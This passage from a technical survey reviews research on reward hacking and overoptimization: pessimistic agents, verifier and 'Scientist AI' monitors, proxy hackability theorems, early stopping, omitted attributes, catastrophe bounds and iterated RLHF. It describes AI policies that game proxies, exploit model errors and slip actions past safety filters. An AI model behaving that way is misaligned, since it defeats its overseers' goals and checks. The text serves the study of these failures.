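The bold plan has a higher expected value than the careful one, 0.81 against 0.6. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only A and B and chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.95, it also considers C, where the bold plan is worth nothing, so it chooses the careful plan.

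A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

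Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, up to a chosen level of complexity. For any such event, a suitable set of models and a high enough β make it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. Developers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance. For example, if nobody has ever tampered with the reward, the agent will probably avoid being the first to do so.

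The guarantee applies to good and bad events alike, so the agent also avoids being the first to do something wonderful. It doesn't protect against kinds of harm that have happened before, so the agent, like a quantilizer, is safest where the error is rare. Padded summaries, for example, are already common, so a pessimistic summarizer could keep writing them.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment is in the set of models. If the set is large enough to make this plausible, such as all environments that a computer program could in principle simulate, the calculation is intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the benefits. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 applies a similar idea to predictions of human behaviour.

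### Can explicit world models make powerful systems safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach to AI safety that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier must produce an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

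*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, another answers questions using those theories, and both track their uncertainty. Such a system could estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

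Both proposals are attractive because predictions are easier to check than values. If a model predicts that a bridge will hold and the bridge falls, the error is obvious, whereas no observation directly shows that a reward model overrates long summaries. Separating the world model from the goal also lets people examine each one without running the agent.

The main objection is that a powerful search will find whatever the model gets wrong, even if the model is accurate on average. In the warehouse example, the model's average error is only about 0.3 parcels, but with 1,000 plans to choose from, its estimate for the chosen plan is 5 parcels too high. Blocking actions that a model classifies as dangerous has the same weakness, which Khattar and colleagues saw with the safety filter on their simulated robot arm.

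A limit on the model's error for every plan would answer the objection. If the warehouse model were never wrong by more than one parcel, the chosen plan could be at most two parcels worse than the best, however many plans the robot compared. A proof that covers everything the system might do has the same advantage over testing a sample of its actions. But such a limit is hard to establish for the model itself, and is most plausible for well-understood physical systems. For an AI that writes persuasive text or runs a company, the model would have to predict how people respond to things they have never seen, and nobody knows how to limit the error of those predictions.

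Bengio and colleagues propose instead to keep the predictor from having goals, so that it has no reason to favour one outcome over another. This removes the pressure on the predictor to mislead, but an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes still selects for the predictor's mistakes, even if neither system intends it. Limiting the number of proposals would help, as would asking people to review actions on which plausible theories disagree.

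Developers could also correct the model as the policy exposes its errors. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest alternating between training the policy in the model and running it in the real world to collect data for updating the model. An exploit then works only until the next round. Failed runs in a video game lose only a few lives, but where a single failure could be a disaster, developers would be using the model to avoid real-world runs.

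## Can limiting the optimizer replace better information about the goal?

Quantilizers and KL penalties only set how strongly a system selects using the information it already has, and that information limits what any amount of selection can gain. Other mitigations add information. Correcting a world model with data from real runs adds information about where the model is wrong, and asking people to compare more summaries does the same for what they want.

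### The lower of two ceilings

Aouad and colleagues treat training on preferences as a choice from a huge pool of possible responses. Each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a new prompt with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. Labelers compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The policy then sees the labels and the prompt and picks a response, staying on average within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain in true reward is at most

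σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The ceiling set by K is again the KL bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. The ceiling set by the data comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so the expected reward from any other response is only the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

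The table gives the ceiling in units of σ for p = 0.01.

| Comparisons | K = 2 nats | K = 5 nats | K = 10 nats | K = 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30 million | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

At a divergence of 2 nats, extra data does not raise the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond about 8.7 nats stops raising the ceiling. Past that point, doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from about 4.2σ to 4.3σ, and reaching 5σ would take more than 13 million. Making the comparisons more relevant helps as much as making them more numerous, because the data affects the ceiling only through the product pM.

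The data ceiling is generous because it assumes that each comparison reveals two exact rewards. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that compares every pair within a small group of responses, and its gain comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling as the budgets grow very large. But 300,000 comparisons cover a group of only about 775 responses. About eight of those suit any one prompt, and the best of eight normal draws averages only 1.4σ above the mean. The theory is therefore more informative about how the gain grows than about its size.

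In the theorem's construction, the ceiling is flat beyond 8.7 nats and the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, so selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the expected true reward. An ordinary reward model is a less accurate estimate, so optimizing against it could still produce the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Testing the growth rate

A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n they tried.

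When the labels always matched the gold ranking, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak. Noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the figure to around 95 or 96%. The results were similar when the team reweighted the answers as an ideal KL-penalized policy would.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in √M explained only 80% of the variation and a line in M only 57%, so the evidence for slow growth is strong. The evidence for √(log M) in particular is weaker, because it has almost the same shape as log M over this range. A line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and a line in log M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) did fit better than log M.

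Each fit had two free constants and did not estimate p, so the experiments do not test the height of the ceiling or a threshold such as 8.7 nats. Choosing n at the peak required gold scores, which HedgeTune also requires. The experiments involved no human labelers or policy training.

Real scores also differ from the model's, since the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side than a normal distribution in all four prompts that the team examined closely. Assuming independence is probably the more serious simplification. In the model, learning that one padded summary is poor gives no information about other padded summaries. A reward model does learn such patterns, so one comparison can affect its scores for many more than two responses, and a bias in the labels can spread just as widely.

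### Is any proxy safe to optimize?

Limiting the optimizer would be unnecessary if the proxy could never mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies how rare such proxies are, and calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning just the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 points on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning the attic half the time and the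 kitchen always earns less on the proxy (0.5) but more on the true measure (1.5).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If policies can vary freely in every direction, even within a small region, and the true reward is not constant, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and two such sums with different weights will disagree about some pair of neighbouring policies unless one is a rescaled version of the other.

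This result still holds under a KL limit. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, all sufficiently small changes to it stay within K nats, however small K is. The limit can reduce how much true reward we lose from a wrong ranking, but some wrong rankings remain.

For a finite list of policies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward, distinguishes at least some policies and is not hackable, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, which was missing from the original result. If the visit counts do lie on one line, any reward that distinguishes the policies can only rank them in the original order or in reverse. The proof constructs the proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. This has little practical use because developers do not know the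 true reward.

The same paper proves a similar result for world models. When policies can vary freely, an imperfect model will almost always reverse the order of some pair of them. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that a safe imperfect model exists.

These definitions are strict. A reversal counts even if the loss in true reward is tiny or training would never reach the policies involved, and Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing both points. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if its best policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Under that definition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable, provided the conditions of its main theorem hold.

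### Stopping before the true reward falls

Even a hackable proxy can be useful if training stops in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when training should stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. The possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space.

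Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward as long as the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face bends the path more, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

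Suppose developers know that the proxy and the true reward are at most θ degrees apart. The stopping rule ends training when the path has bent more than 90 − θ degrees away from the proxy's direction, because further training could then lower the true reward. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. If θ is 60 degrees, training stops much sooner, when the gain drops below 87% of the maximum.

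Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising.

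Developers therefore need information about the goal before they can use the rule to limit the optimizer safely. If the real angle is larger than θ, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule. Developers could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge some of the policy's behaviour, but the rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using their theorems to detect when training needs more information about the true reward. Developers can use that information to improve the proxy, which reduces θ and allows training to continue safely.

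### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Some proxies are inaccurate because they leave out things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that affects several valuable attributes but whose objective includes only some of them. In one example, a recommender's designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

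Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, all four can reach 5, for a total of 20. If it continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

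Under the general theorem, if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The theorem applies when people want more of every attribute, the attributes compete for limited resources, and the system optimizes the proxy completely. The total loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly speaking, any feasible state with an extreme value of one attribute is bad overall.

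Stopping early avoids the loss in the recommender example, but somebody has to notice that diversity and well-being are falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two other ways for people to get better results. People can let the objective refer to the full state, which supports penalizing side effects, or they can change the proxy at regular intervals as they see what the system has done. In theory, changing the proxy this way produces value even if the system makes the worst choices that each proxy permits. Both of these methods give the system information that the original proxy lacked.

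### When most possible outcomes are bad

Poor information about the goal is more dangerous if a capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal would cause a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls would probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursued a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They call a system's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

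In their model, designers specify a proxy once, and the agent then learns how its environment works and maximizes the proxy. The proxy scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, which is what makes it *consequentialist*. To keep the expected true reward above the safety threshold v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · D(v, w)

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D(v, w) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w, and w is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Designers have to identify outcomes that are safe, and they have to identify enough of them that at least one will be attainable.

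For example, if v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and a = one in a million, D is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would supply less than a tenth of this. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the proxy for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid might need millions or billions of terabytes. That figure is an informal illustration and depends on how rare the safe outcomes are and how hard they are to reach.

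The theorem assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other's, so we can't infer from one blackout being bad that another would be. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a reward. The same formula applies, but a is now the highest probability of reaching any one group. Marklund and colleagues argue that a would remain tiny, on the assumption that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

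The argument depends mostly on that assumption. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and its safety limits stay in place". If a were close to 1, the requirement in the example would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. A language model's training text also contains much information about what people want, and any of it that reaches the proxy counts toward the total. The theorem gives serious reason for concern about goals that people cannot describe in broad, reliable categories, but it does not show that most real goals are like that.

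Aouad and colleagues built on a similar selection model but reached a milder conclusion because they assumed that outcomes nobody has labelled are average. Under that assumption, optimizing with too little information merely gains nothing. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an uninformed optimizer reaches far worse outcomes than a harmless, untrained system does. The milder assumption seems reasonable for a summarizer, whose mistakes are mostly bad summaries, but it is harder to defend for an agent that could loosen a grid's safety limits to reduce recorded outages.

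Limiting the optimizer does help in this setting. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, there is some proxy and some KL penalty with which the system does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, does not specify which penalty developers should use. The theorems also do not cover what happens if designers keep updating the objective while the agent acts.

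### Relabelling as the policy changes

Iterated RLHF does update the objective. Wolf and colleagues found less overoptimization with each round, and they also compared several ways of running the rounds. In every round, a gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new proxy, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, even when the proxy was trained only on that round's labels. In that case, the first and fourth proxies were trained on the same number of comparisons, so the improvement must come from labeling answers written by a more optimized policy.

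Fresh labels did not repair policies that had already overoptimized. The most reliable procedure restarted each round from the original policy. When the team instead continued from the latest policy, overoptimization in the second round did lasting damage, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The continued policies had lost much of their variety, so later rounds had little to select from. Starting partway between the original and latest policies helped on average, but not in the runs that had overoptimized most.

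Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again once the policy moved well beyond the answers in the training data, though the gap widened fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore corrected errors near the labelled answers but left others further out. They did not examine which features the policies exploited, so it is unclear whether the errors further out were new or weaker versions of old ones.

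The labels in this experiment came from the same gold model that scored the results, so they were never wrong by the experiment's standard. If human labelers shared a bias, such as a slight preference for long summaries, it would affect the labels in every round.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about repeated retraining. In their survey, they argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots, and that a policy trained on harmless shortcuts can learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator that carries over to other tasks. If so, fixing one error would leave the strategy in place, and the policy might find the next error sooner. They present this as a hypothesis that ties together results from many studies. To test it directly, researchers could repair every known error in a reward model, plant a new one, and measure whether a policy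 with a history of gaming exploits it faster than a policy without that history.
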